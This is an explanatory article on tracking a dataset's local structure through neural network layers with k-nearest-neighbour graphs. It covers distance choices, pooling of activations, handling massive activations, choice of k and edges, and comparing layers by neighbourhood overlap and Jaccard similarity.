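# Tracking a dataset's local structure through a neural network with layer-by-layer nearest-neighbour graphs

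## Layers, activations and nearest-neighbour graphs

A neural network computes its output in steps called layers. Each layer transforms a list of numbers and passes the result on, so the network represents a photograph or a sentence as a series of lists, one per layer. A k-nearest-neighbour graph links each sample in a dataset to the k samples closest to it at one layer. Researchers build one graph per layer and compare the graphs to find where two photographs of dogs become neighbours, or where two sentences that started as neighbours move apart.

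### From a dataset to a cloud of points

Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of ways to compare networks, write a network with L layers as a chain of functions:

f = f⁽ᴸ⁾ ∘ … ∘ f⁽²⁾ ∘ f⁽¹⁾

The function on the right acts first. A layer consists of neurons, each of which produces one number. A layer with D neurons produces a list of D numbers for each input, called the input's activation vector at that layer. Some layers instead produce a stack of two-dimensional maps, which researchers flatten into one long vector. Language models produce a vector for every token (a word or a piece of one), and *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (Jiang, Yang and Tam, 2026) pools these into a single vector per text.

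Running N samples through the network and stacking their activation vectors at one layer gives a table with N rows and D columns, which is the representation of the dataset at that layer. Each row is a point in D-dimensional space, so the dataset forms a cloud of N points at each layer. The points rarely fill the space because real data tend to lie on surfaces that may be twisted but have few dimensions (Doimo, 2025, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*). The intrinsic dimension of a representation is the number of coordinates needed to describe the cloud locally, and it is usually far below D.

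Point clouds from different layers are hard to compare directly because their coordinates need not correspond and may differ in number. But every layer represents the same N samples, so graphs built on those samples can be compared across layers by which pairs they connect.

### Neighbours at one layer

Finding neighbours requires a measure of distance. The Euclidean distance between activation vectors x and y is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their coordinates. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between the vectors, not on their lengths. It equals 1 − (x·y)/(‖x‖‖y‖), where x·y is the sum of the products of matching coordinates and ‖x‖ is the length of x.

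Euclidean and cosine distance can give different nearest neighbours. For example, among the points (1, 0), (10, 0) and (1, 1), the nearest neighbour of (1, 0) by Euclidean distance is (1, 1), which is one unit away. By cosine distance it is (10, 0), which points in the same direction.

Once the distance is fixed, each sample i has a neighbour list at layer l, which contains the k other samples closest to it. The k-nearest-neighbour graph has the N samples as nodes and an arrow from each sample to every member of its list. Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, write the graph as an adjacency matrix, an N × N table in which the entry in row i and column j is 1 if j is in the neighbour list of i, and 0 otherwise. Every row adds up to k, but the column sums can vary because a sample can appear in many lists or in none.

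A toy case with four samples, one coordinate and k = 1 shows what changes from layer to layer.

| Sample | Position at layer 1 | Neighbour at layer 1 | Position at layer 2 | Neighbour at layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | B | 0 | B |
| B | 1 | A | 5 | C |
| C | 3 | B | 6 | B |
| D | 7 | C | 9 | C |

Only B has a new nearest neighbour. A's nearest neighbour is still B, although the distance between them has grown from 1 to 5, because the graph records only which point is nearest, not the distance. Nearest neighbours also need not be mutual. At layer 1, C points to B, but B points to A.

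For any sample of interest, these graphs show which other samples are nearby at a given layer and at which layer those neighbours change. How accurately the graphs describe the underlying surface depends on the sampling. Hehl, von Renesse and Weber (2025), in *Neural Feature Geometry Evolves as Discrete Ricci Flow*, rely on earlier mathematical results that nearest-neighbour graphs preserve geometric properties of a surface, including curvature, when the samples are dense enough. A few thousand photographs may well be too sparse for that, in which case the graph still records the distances among those photographs exactly but describes the space between them only roughly.

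### Probes and whole-layer similarity scores

Researchers more commonly study a layer with a probe, a small classifier trained on activation vectors to predict some property of the input, such as its class. The probe is usually a linear model or a small multi-layer network (*Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, 2025). If it does well on new samples, the layer holds the property in a form that a simple classifier can use.

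A linear probe can separate two classes perfectly with almost any arrangement of neighbours. Suppose one coordinate is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, while a hundred others vary widely with lighting and background. The probe can put all its weight on the one useful coordinate and separate the animals perfectly. Nearest neighbours depend on all 101 coordinates, so an image's neighbours will match it in lighting and background but be cats or dogs more or less at random. Unlike a neighbour graph, a probe also needs labels and training.

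The other common tool compares two whole layers and gives a single number. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) for this purpose, and it is still widely used. For each layer, CKA builds an N × N table of the similarities between all N samples, then measures how well the two tables match on a scale from 0 to 1. With 10,000 samples there are about 50 million pairs. The lists of 10 nearest neighbours cover at most 100,000 of them, or 0.2%, so the score mostly reflects relations between distant samples.

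A CKA of 0.8 could mean that the entire cloud of activations shifted a little, or that one class moved a long way while the rest stayed put. In *Inter-layer Information Similarity Assessment of Deep Neural Networks*, Hryniowski and Wong (2020) object that whole-layer scores in general offer no way to measure how a local region of the data changes. Jiang and colleagues likewise point out that a rotation of the cloud's main directions and a reshuffling of neighbours are separate events, even when they produce similar overall scores.

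Comparing neighbour lists between layers gives one value per sample, so one can see which samples' neighbours changed. Averaging these values over the dataset loses that information, and Klabunde and colleagues suggest looking at their distribution as well as the mean.

The two approaches differ partly because they measure similarity at different scales. CKA has a version with a Gaussian kernel, which gives weight only to pairs within a chosen range. Doimo and colleagues set that range to a fifth of the average distance to the first neighbour on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, and the resulting curve across layers resembled the curve of shared neighbours. The curve for the standard linear version rose steadily from the early layers on. A similarity score can therefore be made local, but a single number still does not show where the change occurred.

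### Graphs of samples and graphs of neurons

The table of activations has a row for each sample and a column for each neuron, and researchers build graphs with either as nodes. The graphs described so far use samples. In *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026), the nodes are neurons, and the weight of an edge is the correlation between two neurons' activations across the tokens of an input. Such graphs describe how a layer's neurons work together, but not which inputs the layer represents similarly.

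Wang (2026), in *Spectral structural distortion reveals redundant neurons in neural networks*, also builds k-nearest-neighbour graphs at each hidden layer, but these connect neurons that respond similarly over a set of inputs, rather than the inputs themselves. Wang builds one graph from the values going into the neurons and one from the values coming out, then prunes the neurons that contribute least to the difference between the two graphs.

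Sample graphs and neuron graphs can be told apart by their number of nodes. A sample graph has N nodes at every layer, while the size of a neuron graph depends on the layer's width. Rotating the cloud of points preserves the distances between samples but mixes the columns of the table, so it can change every edge of a neuron graph. Klabunde and colleagues report this difference in their survey for modularity, which measures how strongly a graph divides into groups. Rotation can change the neuron version of modularity but not the sample version.

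### Where the method comes from

Researchers first counted preserved neighbours in data visualisation. A program that plots data with hundreds of coordinates in two dimensions has to distort something, and users need to know how much. *A New Method for Performance Analysis in Nonlinear Dimensionality Reduction* (2017) traces the early measures to research on self-organising maps, a kind of neural network that Teuvo Kohonen introduced in 1982 for drawing such plots.

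Venna and Kaski (2005), in *Local multidimensional scaling with controlled tradeoff between trustworthiness and continuity*, using measures from their own work of 2001, separate two kinds of error. Samples that were far apart may land next to each other on the display, which lowers its trustworthiness. Samples that were close may end up apart, which lowers its continuity. Their formula for trustworthiness is

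M₁(k) = 1 − 2 / [Nk(2N − 3k − 1)] × Σ (r(i, j) − k)

The sum runs over every false neighbour j of every sample i, and r(i, j) is j's rank by distance from i in the original space. With k = 10, a false neighbour that ranks 11th adds 1 to the sum, and one that ranks 500th adds 490. Continuity uses the same formula with the two spaces swapped.

*How to Evaluate Dimensionality Reduction?* (2011) covers a simpler measure, which counts the points that stay inside the neighbourhood of size K when the original data are mapped to a display. If two layers of a network replace the data and the display, this count becomes neighbourhood overlap, the fraction of a sample's k nearest neighbours that both layers share, averaged over all samples. A false neighbour on a display is an error because the original data are the reference, but neither layer is a reference for the other. With k fixed, a sample also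 gains exactly as many neighbours as it loses between the two layers.

By then, graphs over samples had also been used with neural networks. *Laplacian Networks* (2018) used weighted similarity graphs at each layer and measured the total similarity between samples of different classes, which is expected to fall with depth. To make the network more robust, the method limits how much this total can drop from one layer to the next during training. Lassance, Bontonou and colleagues (2021), in *Graphs as Tools to Improve Deep Learning Methods*, review this work, most of which uses graphs to improve networks.

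Two papers from 2020 used neighbour lists at every layer to describe what a network does to its data. Doimo and colleagues applied them to 90,000 ImageNet photographs in large image classifiers and found that neighbours change abruptly near the output. Hryniowski and Wong, who do not cite that paper, followed pairs of handwritten digits through LeNet-5, a small network from 1998. The models in both papers are now dated. In 2025 Hehl and colleagues used neighbour graphs on more than 20,000 small trained networks, and in 2026 Jiang and colleagues compared neighbour lists between adjacent layers in 31 language and text-embedding models.

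### What leaves the neighbours unchanged

Rotating, reflecting, shifting or uniformly rescaling all the activation vectors in a layer does not change a graph built from Euclidean distances. If every activation vector x becomes aQx + b, where a is a positive number, Q a rotation or reflection and b a fixed vector, then every distance is multiplied by a, so the order of distances stays the same. Reordering the neurons is a special case of Q.

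A general linear map can change a point's nearest neighbour because it may stretch some directions more than others. For example, among the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2), the nearest neighbour of (0, 0) is (1, 0). Stretching the first coordinate tenfold moves (1, 0) to (10, 0), so (0, 2) becomes the nearest neighbour.

Cosine neighbours follow slightly different rules.

| Change to the representation | Euclidean neighbours | Cosine neighbours |
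|---|---|---|
| Rotation, reflection, reordering of neurons | Same | Same |
| Uniform scaling | Same | Same |
| Shift of all points by one vector | Same | Can change |
| Separate positive scaling of each sample's vector | Can change | Same |
| General linear map | Can change | Can change |

Kornblith and colleagues argued in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that a similarity index should ignore rotation and uniform scaling but be sensitive to general linear maps. Euclidean neighbour lists meet both criteria. The drawback is that an invertible linear map can change the neighbours without changing the network's output, because a later layer can undo the map.

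These rules help identify which part of a layer changes the neighbours. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant vector, the bias, and applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The bias shifts every point by the same amount, so by itself it doesn't change any point's Euclidean neighbours. Hehl and colleagues prove that a wide enough matrix of random weights preserves the whole graph with high probability if, for every sample, the next neighbour is clearly farther away than the kth. For 1,000 samples and a gap of about 11% in distance, their bound guarantees a 99% chance at a width of roughly 8,200 neurons.

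Real data seldom have gaps like that. If points are spread evenly in ten dimensions, the 31st neighbour is typically only about 0.3% farther away than the 30th, and the bound requires a width in the millions. The theorem is better read as a reason to expect little change from random weights than as a guarantee for a particular dataset. A second theorem extends the result to training, again for very wide networks, whose weights stay close to their starting values. In networks of ordinary width, the weights can change much more and stretch the cloud unevenly.

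ReLU can change a point's nearest neighbour on its own. Consider the points (−5, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 3). The second is 5 units from the first and 2 from the third, so its nearest neighbour is the third. ReLU moves the first point to (0, 1), where it coincides with the second and becomes its nearest neighbour. Hehl and colleagues prove that for any three samples there is a distance-preserving linear map after which ReLU changes the order of their distances. A layer can therefore change the graph even if its weights preserve every distance.

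## Building one graph per layer

Building a set of graphs from a trained network takes seven decisions, most of which can change the neighbour lists. Comparisons across layers are meaningful only if these decisions are the same for every layer.

### Choosing the samples

A sample's neighbours can only come from the dataset, so a husky can't have another husky as a neighbour if the dataset contains only one husky. Doimo and colleagues picked 300 ImageNet classes at random and took 300 photographs from each. Because the classes are the same size, a neighbour picked at random has the same 0.33% chance of sharing a sample's label in every class. Their results held at other dataset sizes, as long as the ratio of classes to photographs per class stayed fixed.

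Natural categories often differ in size. In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) used transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to study proteins and images. They kept only protein superfamilies (groups with a common ancestor) with at least ten members, which left 10,256 proteins in 288 superfamilies.

To save time, Jiang and colleagues computed neighbour lists for at most 500 randomly chosen samples, called anchors, and used the same anchors at every layer. With 90,000 samples, searching for the neighbours of 500 anchors takes 1/180 of the work of a full search. If overlap varies between samples with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 500 anchors has a standard error of about 0.009. Finding hubs still requires the full graph, because it involves counting how often each sample appears in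 all the other samples' lists.

Near-duplicates should be removed first, because two copies of a photograph stay neighbours at practically every layer, whatever the network does. If every photograph has one copy and k = 10, the overlap between any two layers cannot fall below 0.1. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, which compares the neighbours that image models and text models find, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) removed near-duplicates from their larger datasets for this reason. One way to find them is to run all samples through a separate model and inspect the closest pairs. Using a separate model keeps the network under study from determining which samples count as duplicates.

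### Choosing where to read the activations

Hryniowski and Wong build graphs at 12 points in LeNet-5: the input and the output of every convolution, ReLU, pooling step and matrix multiplication. Comparing the graphs before and after a ReLU shows how much the ReLU alone changes them. In a very deep network, building a graph after every operation produces hundreds of graphs, many nearly identical. Doimo and colleagues instead use the output of each block in ResNet classifiers, and the pooling and final layers in VGG classifiers. Both families reduce the resolution of their feature maps at these points, which makes networks of different depths easier to compare.

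A transformer keeps a running vector for every token, and each block adds an update to that vector. Before computing an update, the block usually normalises the vector. In many recent models, it divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. The division can change Euclidean neighbours but not cosine neighbours, while the learned weights can change both. A graph can be built from the vectors before normalisation, which the network carries forward, or from the normalised vectors, which the next operation receives.

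Valeriani and colleagues used the activations after the first normalisation in each block. For the largest version of Image GPT, a transformer that predicts images pixel by pixel, they also checked the activations after the attention step, which moves information between tokens. Intrinsic dimension and label agreement followed similar curves at both points. Individual neighbour lists could still differ, since different neighbours can give the same label agreement.

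### Turning each input into one vector

For images, flattening keeps every number in a layer's maps, so two photographs of the same dog can be far apart if the dog is on the left in one and on the right in the other. Average pooling replaces each map with its mean, which discards position and shortens the vector. In the smallest Image GPT, averaging over tokens gives 512 coordinates per image, compared with 524,288 for flattening. Valeriani and colleagues considered it unfeasible to compute distances between 90,000 flattened images on their hardware, so they averaged.

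In a test on a smaller image classifier, pooling lowered the intrinsic dimension, especially in the early layers, which had only 16 maps, but the curve across layers kept its general shape. Pooling is therefore riskiest where a layer has few maps, because a handful of averages may not be enough to tell the images apart.

For text, the choice of vector determines what it means for two points to be neighbours.

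| One point per | What neighbours have in common | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Text, from its last token | The model is in a similar state at the end of the text, often because it expects a similar continuation | The final word or punctuation mark can dominate |
| Text, from the mean over its tokens | Similar content overall | Word order counts for less, and unusual tokens can distort the mean |
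| Token | A similar word, or a similar role in context | Many more points, and common words fill the lists |
| Vocabulary entry, averaged over its occurrences | Similar average use | Different senses of a word merge |

The last token is a natural choice in a causal language model because each token has access only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last can draw on the whole text. Jiang and colleagues used each model's recommended pooling where there was one. This matches how people use the models, but a difference between two models may then come from their pooling methods.

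Averaging over tokens can badly distort similarities in causal models. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) found that it gave a cosine similarity of about 1.000 for almost any two words, even random pairs, because a single early token had activations large enough to dominate the average. Cárdenas Piepereit fixed this by excluding the first position and special tokens such as start-of-text markers.

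Euclidean distance doesn't solve this problem if the texts differ in length. Suppose the first token has the same vector, of length 1,000, in every text, and all other tokens have vectors of length 10. The first token contributes a vector of length 100 to the mean of a 10-token text, but only 50 to that of a 20-token text. The other tokens can offset at most 19 of this difference of 50, so every 10-token text is closer to every other 10-token text than to any 20-token text. The graph would then group texts by length, regardless of content.

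Researchers call these extreme values massive activations. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes them as typically fewer than ten values, a few orders of magnitude larger than the rest, which often occur at the first token, a full stop or a line break. Leaving out the first token may therefore not be enough, so the length of the activation vector is worth checking at every position. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), which used Qwen3-4B as its main example, massive activations emerged at one layer and kept nearly the same size and direction in later layers. If they are included in the average, the graph can change abruptly at the layer where they emerge, for reasons unrelated to the content of the texts.

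Using one point per token creates a problem if every text begins with the same marker. A causal model produces an identical vector for that marker in every text, which adds thousands of exact duplicates to the dataset.

### Choosing the distance and preprocessing

Euclidean distance suits cases where the length of an activation vector may carry information. Doimo and colleagues and Hryniowski and Wong used it for image classifiers. Jiang and colleagues used cosine distance, which fits text-embedding models because search systems usually compare their outputs by angle. The same software can handle both. For vectors of length 1,

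‖x − y‖² = 2 − 2(x·y),

so dividing each vector by its length and then searching by Euclidean distance gives the cosine neighbours.

Centring means subtracting the layer's average activation vector from every sample. Because this shifts every sample by the same amount, it affects only cosine neighbours. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, averaged the activation vectors of each vocabulary entry in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. At the last layer, the centre of these averages was 379 units from the origin, while the averages were typically 115 units from the centre. Two points at that typical distance from the centre, in perpendicular directions, have a cosine similarity of about 0.92 before centring and 0 afterwards. However, after centring, a small change to a point near the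 centre can greatly change its direction, so its cosine neighbours can be close to arbitrary.

A few coordinates can also dominate the distance. In the five language models Adler and colleagues examined, a handful of coordinates were 10 to 100 times larger than the median. They flagged a coordinate if, at any layer, its root mean square over the vocabulary averages exceeded 15 times that layer's median.

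| Model | Coordinates | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 768 | 10 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3,072 | 10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 14 |
| Qwen-3-14B | 5,120 | 53 |

These coordinates have nearly the same value whatever the input. A perfectly constant coordinate doesn't affect Euclidean distance, and centring removes its effect on cosine similarity as well. But when a coordinate's values are large, even small relative variations can contribute much of the distance. Suppose a layer has 768 coordinates, of which 758 have a standard deviation of 1 and the other ten have a typical size of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Those ten account for 57% of the average squared distance between samples.

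A coordinate's share of the total variance equals its share of the average squared Euclidean distance, so one can quickly check whether ten coordinates determine most of the graph. If they do, one can set them to their average values, rebuild the graph and report both versions. Adler and colleagues set such coordinates to their averages when predicting how the vocabulary averages change from layer to layer. This improved the final-layer predictions for three models but slightly worsened them for the two Llama models, so these coordinates aren't always just noise.

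Standardising divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so no coordinate can dominate the distances. But it also gives a neuron that barely responds to anything as much weight as one that separates cats from dogs. Koepke and colleagues took a milder approach, scaling vectors to length 1 and clamping extreme values at a threshold based on the 95th percentile.

Neighbour lists are less sensitive to large values than some other measures. When Cárdenas Piepereit compared two language models, CKA at the middle layers was only 0.013–0.015 for the trained models, against 0.81–0.82 for untrained copies. Shared-neighbour scores gave the more plausible order, with the trained models more similar (0.18–0.30) than the untrained copies (0.05–0.06). But a large coordinate still affects the list if it determines which sample is closest.

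### Choosing k

If k is very small, the results are noisy. With k = 1, a sample either keeps its only neighbour or loses it. If k exceeds the number of other samples in a class, the neighbour lists for that class must include samples from other classes, even when the network separates the classes perfectly.

| Study | Data | Samples | Class size | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hryniowski and Wong | Handwritten digits | About 60,000 | About 6,000 | 15, 100, 6,000 and 12,000 |
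| Doimo and colleagues | Photographs | 90,000 | 300 | 30 |
| Valeriani and colleagues | Photographs | 90,000 | 300 | 30 |
| Valeriani and colleagues | Proteins | 10,256 | 10 or more | 10 |
| Koepke and colleagues | Image–text pairs | 1,024 to 15 million | No classes | 1, 10 and 1% of the samples |

Doimo and colleagues set k to a tenth of the class size and found similar curves over a wide range of k. The sharp change near the output became hard to see only at k = 300, the full class size. Valeriani and colleagues varied k from 1 to 50, and the shape of their curves also changed little. For proteins, the values were lower at k = 50 because some superfamilies have fewer than 50 members. Even k = 10 is slightly too large for the smallest superfamilies, since a protein in a superfamily of ten has only nine possible partners.

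If the classes are large, a reasonable starting point for k is a tenth of the size of the smallest class, along with a few values above and below it. The scale a given k covers also depends on the size of the dataset, so Koepke and colleagues included a k that grows with it.

### Choosing the edges

Hryniowski and Wong considered three ways to turn neighbour lists into edges. They chose directed edges, the arrows used so far. The alternatives are to connect two samples if either lists the other (the union), or only if both do (mutual edges). The four-sample example from the previous section, where k = 1, shows the differences.

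| Edges | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Neighbours per sample in general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directed | A→B, B→A, C→B, D→C | A→B, B→C, C→B, D→C | Exactly k |
| Union | A–B, B–C, C–D | A–B, B–C, C–D | At least k, sometimes far more |
| Mutual | A–B | B–C | At most k, sometimes none |

B's nearest neighbour changes from A to C, but the union graph is the same at both layers. The mutual graph changes completely and leaves two samples without neighbours at each layer. Directed edges are the best default for comparing layers because they give every sample equal weight and record every change in the neighbour lists. Mutual edges are useful for finding groups of samples that are close together, and the union suits methods that need an undirected graph with no isolated samples.

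Another option is to connect each sample to everything within a fixed radius. Samples in crowded regions then get many neighbours and outliers get none, which may be what one wants at a single layer. Across layers, a fixed radius works poorly because distances change so much. In GPT-2, the average distance of the vocabulary averages from their centre grew from 2.7 at the input to 115 at the last layer, so a radius that suits the input would leave almost every point without neighbours there. Hryniowski and Wong also point out that if one sample is an extreme outlier, a radius large enough to give every sample a neighbour may connect some samples to nearly all others. Jiang and colleagues avoided the problem of scale in one of their measures by setting the cut-off at a percentile of each layer's distances.

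Both approaches can fill a list with redundant neighbours, such as ten frames from the same video. Shekkizhar and Ortega (2019), in *Graph Construction from Data using Non Negative Kernel regression (NNK Graphs)*, proposed a method that removes them. It starts with the k nearest candidates and converts distances into similarities, for example with the Gaussian kernel

K(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

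where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. It then tries to reconstruct the sample as a weighted sum of its candidates, in a space where K acts as the dot product. The weights θ cannot be negative, and they minimise

½ θᵀK_SS θ − θᵀK_Si,

where K_SS holds the similarities among the candidates and K_Si those between the candidates and sample i. Candidates with zero weight drop out. If a candidate is similar to one that is already in use, it adds little to the reconstruction and usually gets no weight.

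Bolević, Brajović and colleagues (2026), in *GraphNNK*, give the condition under which two candidates a and b both stay:

K(a, b) < K(i, a) / K(i, b) < 1 / K(a, b)

With a Gaussian kernel and a closer to i than b, this reduces to d(i, a)² + d(a, b)² > d(i, b)², where d is the Euclidean distance. For example, if i is at 0 and a is at 1 on a line, the method discards a candidate b at 2, since 1 + 1 is less than 4, but keeps one at −2, since 1 + 9 is more than 4. The method thus discards points that lie behind a closer neighbour and keeps those in other directions.

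The number of neighbours now varies between samples and layers, so it can change even if the nearest samples stay the same. Duplicates are still a problem, because an exact copy of a sample reconstructs it perfectly and becomes its only neighbour. Plain lists are easier to interpret when tracking samples across layers, and the non-negative version is a useful second check for datasets with many similar samples.

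### Searching for the neighbours

Exact search compares every sample with every other. For 90,000 samples that is about 4 billion pairs. In the largest Image GPT, each pooled activation vector has 1,536 coordinates. The fastest way to get all the distances is to multiply the table of activations by its own transpose, which takes

2 × 90,000² × 1,536 ≈ 25 trillion operations.

A graphics card that sustains 10 trillion operations a second finishes this in about 2.5 seconds per layer, plus the time to select the k smallest distances. The full table of distances would take 32 GB of memory, but processing 1,000 samples at a time requires only 0.36 GB.

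With k = 30 and 4 bytes per entry, the neighbour lists take up only 10.8 MB per layer, or about 520 MB for all 48 blocks. The activations need far more room. *DeepEverest*, He, Daum and Balazinska's paper on a system for searching activations, reports that those of ResNet-50 for just 10,000 images occupy 1.35 TB. It is therefore best to pool each batch's activations as they come out of the network and discard the unpooled values. The pooled vectors for all 48 blocks take up 27 GB, so a single pass over the data is enough.

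Exact search is still practical for a million points, taking about five minutes per layer on the same card. It is also practical for much larger datasets if only some samples need neighbour lists. Koepke and colleagues searched up to 15 million samples exactly, but for only 1,024 queries. For larger searches, approximate methods save time by examining only the most promising candidates. Shekkizhar and Ortega cite methods whose running time grows roughly as N^1.14, so doubling the dataset multiplies the search time by about 2.2 rather than four.

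Approximate search misses some neighbours. Its recall is the fraction of the true k nearest neighbours that it finds, and one can measure it by comparing its results with the exact neighbours of 1,000 random samples. Recall needs to be measured at every layer, because the same settings may work well at one layer and badly at another. Even when recall is high, the missed neighbours can distort the results. If two searches each find 95% of the true neighbours and miss different ones at random, two identical layers will appear to share only about 90% of their neighbours. With 90,000 samples, exact search is fast enough to use instead, which avoids the problem.

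The listing below covers the whole procedure with directed edges and exact search.

```
remove near-duplicates from the samples
choose layers, pooling, distance and k

for each batch of samples:
    run the network on the batch
    for each layer l:
        for text: leave out special tokens and position 0
        X[l][batch] = pool(activations at l)

for each layer l:
    subtract the mean row from X[l]
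    check each coordinate's share of the variance;
        if a few dominate, repeat the steps below without them
    if using cosine: divide each row by its length
    for each block of 1,000 rows:
        d = distances from these rows to all rows of X[l]
        set each sample's distance to itself to infinity
        lists[l][block] = the k nearest samples for each row
    save lists[l]
```

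## Measuring how many neighbours two layers share

If sample i's neighbour lists at two layers have s samples in common, its overlap is

oᵢ = s / k,

and neighbourhood overlap is the average of oᵢ over the dataset. Doimo and colleagues write it with the adjacency matrices A of layers l and m:

χ = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/k) Σⱼ Aˡᵢⱼ Aᵐᵢⱼ

The product of the two entries is 1 only if j is in both of i's lists, so the inner sum is s.

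### Overlap and Jaccard similarity

Hryniowski and Wong and Jiang and colleagues use Jaccard similarity instead, which divides s by the number of distinct samples in the two lists combined. Together the lists have 2k entries, and this total counts each shared neighbour twice, so

Jᵢ = s / (2k − s) = oᵢ / (2 − oᵢ).

In the other direction, oᵢ = 2Jᵢ / (1 + Jᵢ). The two measures agree at 0 and 1 and differ everywhere in between.

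| Overlap of one sample | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 |

An overlap of 0.50 in one paper and a Jaccard value of 0.33 in another may therefore describe the same amount of change. The gap between two values also depends on the measure. In ResNet-152, an image classifier with 152 layers, Doimo and colleagues found an overlap of about 0.95 between consecutive layers for most of the network and 0.55 at one point near the output. If all samples had the same overlap, the Jaccard values would be 0.90 and 0.38, a considerably larger drop.

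The conversion between overlap and Jaccard similarity is exact only for a single sample. An average overlap of 0.5 corresponds to an average Jaccard similarity of 0.33 if every sample keeps half its neighbours, but 0.5 if half the samples keep all their neighbours and the other half keep none. An average overlap of o corresponds to an average Jaccard similarity between o/(2 − o) and o. Published averages can't be converted more precisely than this without the values for individual samples.

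Overlap is easier to interpret, since 0.7 means that 70% of the neighbours are the same. Jaccard similarity is more useful when the lists differ in length, as they do with union edges or non-negative kernel regression, because there is no single k to divide by.

### The score expected by chance

Two lists can share a neighbour by accident. To find out how often, imagine matching the samples of the two layers at random. Sample i's list at layer m is then a random choice of k out of the N − 1 other samples, so each of its k neighbours at layer l has a probability of k/(N − 1) of being in it. The expected number of shared neighbours is k²/(N − 1). Dividing by k gives the chance level of overlap:

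k / (N − 1)

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove the same result for two statistically independent representations. They call the measure mutual k-nearest neighbours, although it doesn't require the mutual edges described earlier.

| Samples | k | Chance level of overlap | Shared neighbours expected per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 | 30 | 0.00033 | 0.01 |
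| 1,024 | 10 | 0.0098 | 0.1 |
| 60,000 | 12,000 | 0.20 | 2,400 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.8 |

Doimo and colleagues used the settings in the top row, where an overlap of 0.02 would be 60 times the chance level. Gröger and colleagues used 1,024 image–text pairs with k = 10, where the same overlap would be only twice the chance level. The row with 60,000 samples uses the largest k that Hryniowski and Wong tried on handwritten digits. Overlap tends to rise with k partly because the chance level does, and it must reach 1 once every neighbour list contains all the other samples.

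When the neighbour lists are short compared with the dataset, the chance level of Jaccard similarity is about half that of overlap. Neither chance level depends on layer width, which helps when comparing layers of different widths. But Gröger and colleagues show that the chance level of standard CKA grows with width when the number of samples is fixed.

If the chance level c is too large to ignore, one can rescale the overlap o as (o − c)/(1 − c), which is 0 at chance and 1 for identical lists. A permutation test estimates how far a score can stray from c by luck. Two layers of the same network can easily score above chance because the later layer is computed from the earlier one, so even an untrained network usually preserves many neighbours.

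### Six samples on a line

In a small example with k = 2, six samples lie on a line, and only C moves between layer 1 and layer 2.

| Sample | Position at layer 1 | Neighbours at layer 1 | Position at layer 2 | Neighbours at layer 2 | Shared | Overlap | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | B, C | 0 | B, D | B | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| B | 1 | A, C | 1 | A, D | A | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| C | 2.1 | B, A | 5.4 | D, E | none | 0 | 0 |
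| D | 5 | E, F | 5 | C, E | E | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| E | 6 | D, F | 6 | C, D | D | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| F | 7.2 | E, D | 7.2 | E, C | E | 0.5 | 0.33 |

The lists share 5 of 12 neighbours, so the overlap is 5/12 = 0.42. The average Jaccard similarity is (5 × 1/3 + 0)/6 = 0.28. Applying the conversion formula to the average overlap would give 0.26, which is slightly too low because the overlap varies between samples. The chance level of overlap is 2/5 = 0.40.

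Only C moved, but all six lists changed. In the lists of A and B, D replaced C, although D is as far from them as before. C entered the lists of D, E and F, and in each it displaced a neighbour that had not moved. A sample's list can therefore change even if the sample itself stays still, because a neighbour moved away or another sample came closer.

The average is also almost useless here. The overlap of 0.42 is close to the chance level of 0.40, as it would be for two unrelated layers, even though five of the six samples have not moved. With random matching, the overlap of one sample has a standard deviation of 0.3. If the samples were independent, the average of six would have a standard deviation of about 0.12, so anything from 0.28 to 0.52 would be unremarkable. The Jaccard similarity of 0.28 is just below its chance level of 0.30, while the overlap is just above its own.

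In a larger dataset, one moving sample changes the average overlap much less. Suppose one of 1,000 samples moves to a new region, with k = 10. Its own list changes completely. It also typically drops out of about ten other lists and enters about ten more, and each of these lists loses one of its ten original neighbours. The average overlap falls only to about 0.997. A hub is an exception because its move can change hundreds of lists.

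### Choosing the reference layer

A curve of overlap against depth needs a reference layer, and the usual choices are the next layer, the input and the output.

Comparing each layer with the next shows how quickly neighbours change. In ResNet-152, the overlap of 0.95 means that about 5% of neighbours change per layer. If each layer replaced a random 5% and no neighbour came back, half the original neighbours would be gone after 14 layers. Doimo and colleagues found that losing half took 20 to 30 layers in the middle of the network. The difference may be partly because 0.95 is approximate, and probably also because some neighbours near the end of the list drop out at one layer and return at a later one.

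The rate also depends on how often one reads the activations. If lost neighbours never return, a network with 12 steps and an overlap of 0.80 per step keeps less than 10% of its original neighbours, and so does one with 48 steps and an overlap of 0.95, although the first may look much less stable. Networks of different depths are easier to compare over equal fractions of their depth.

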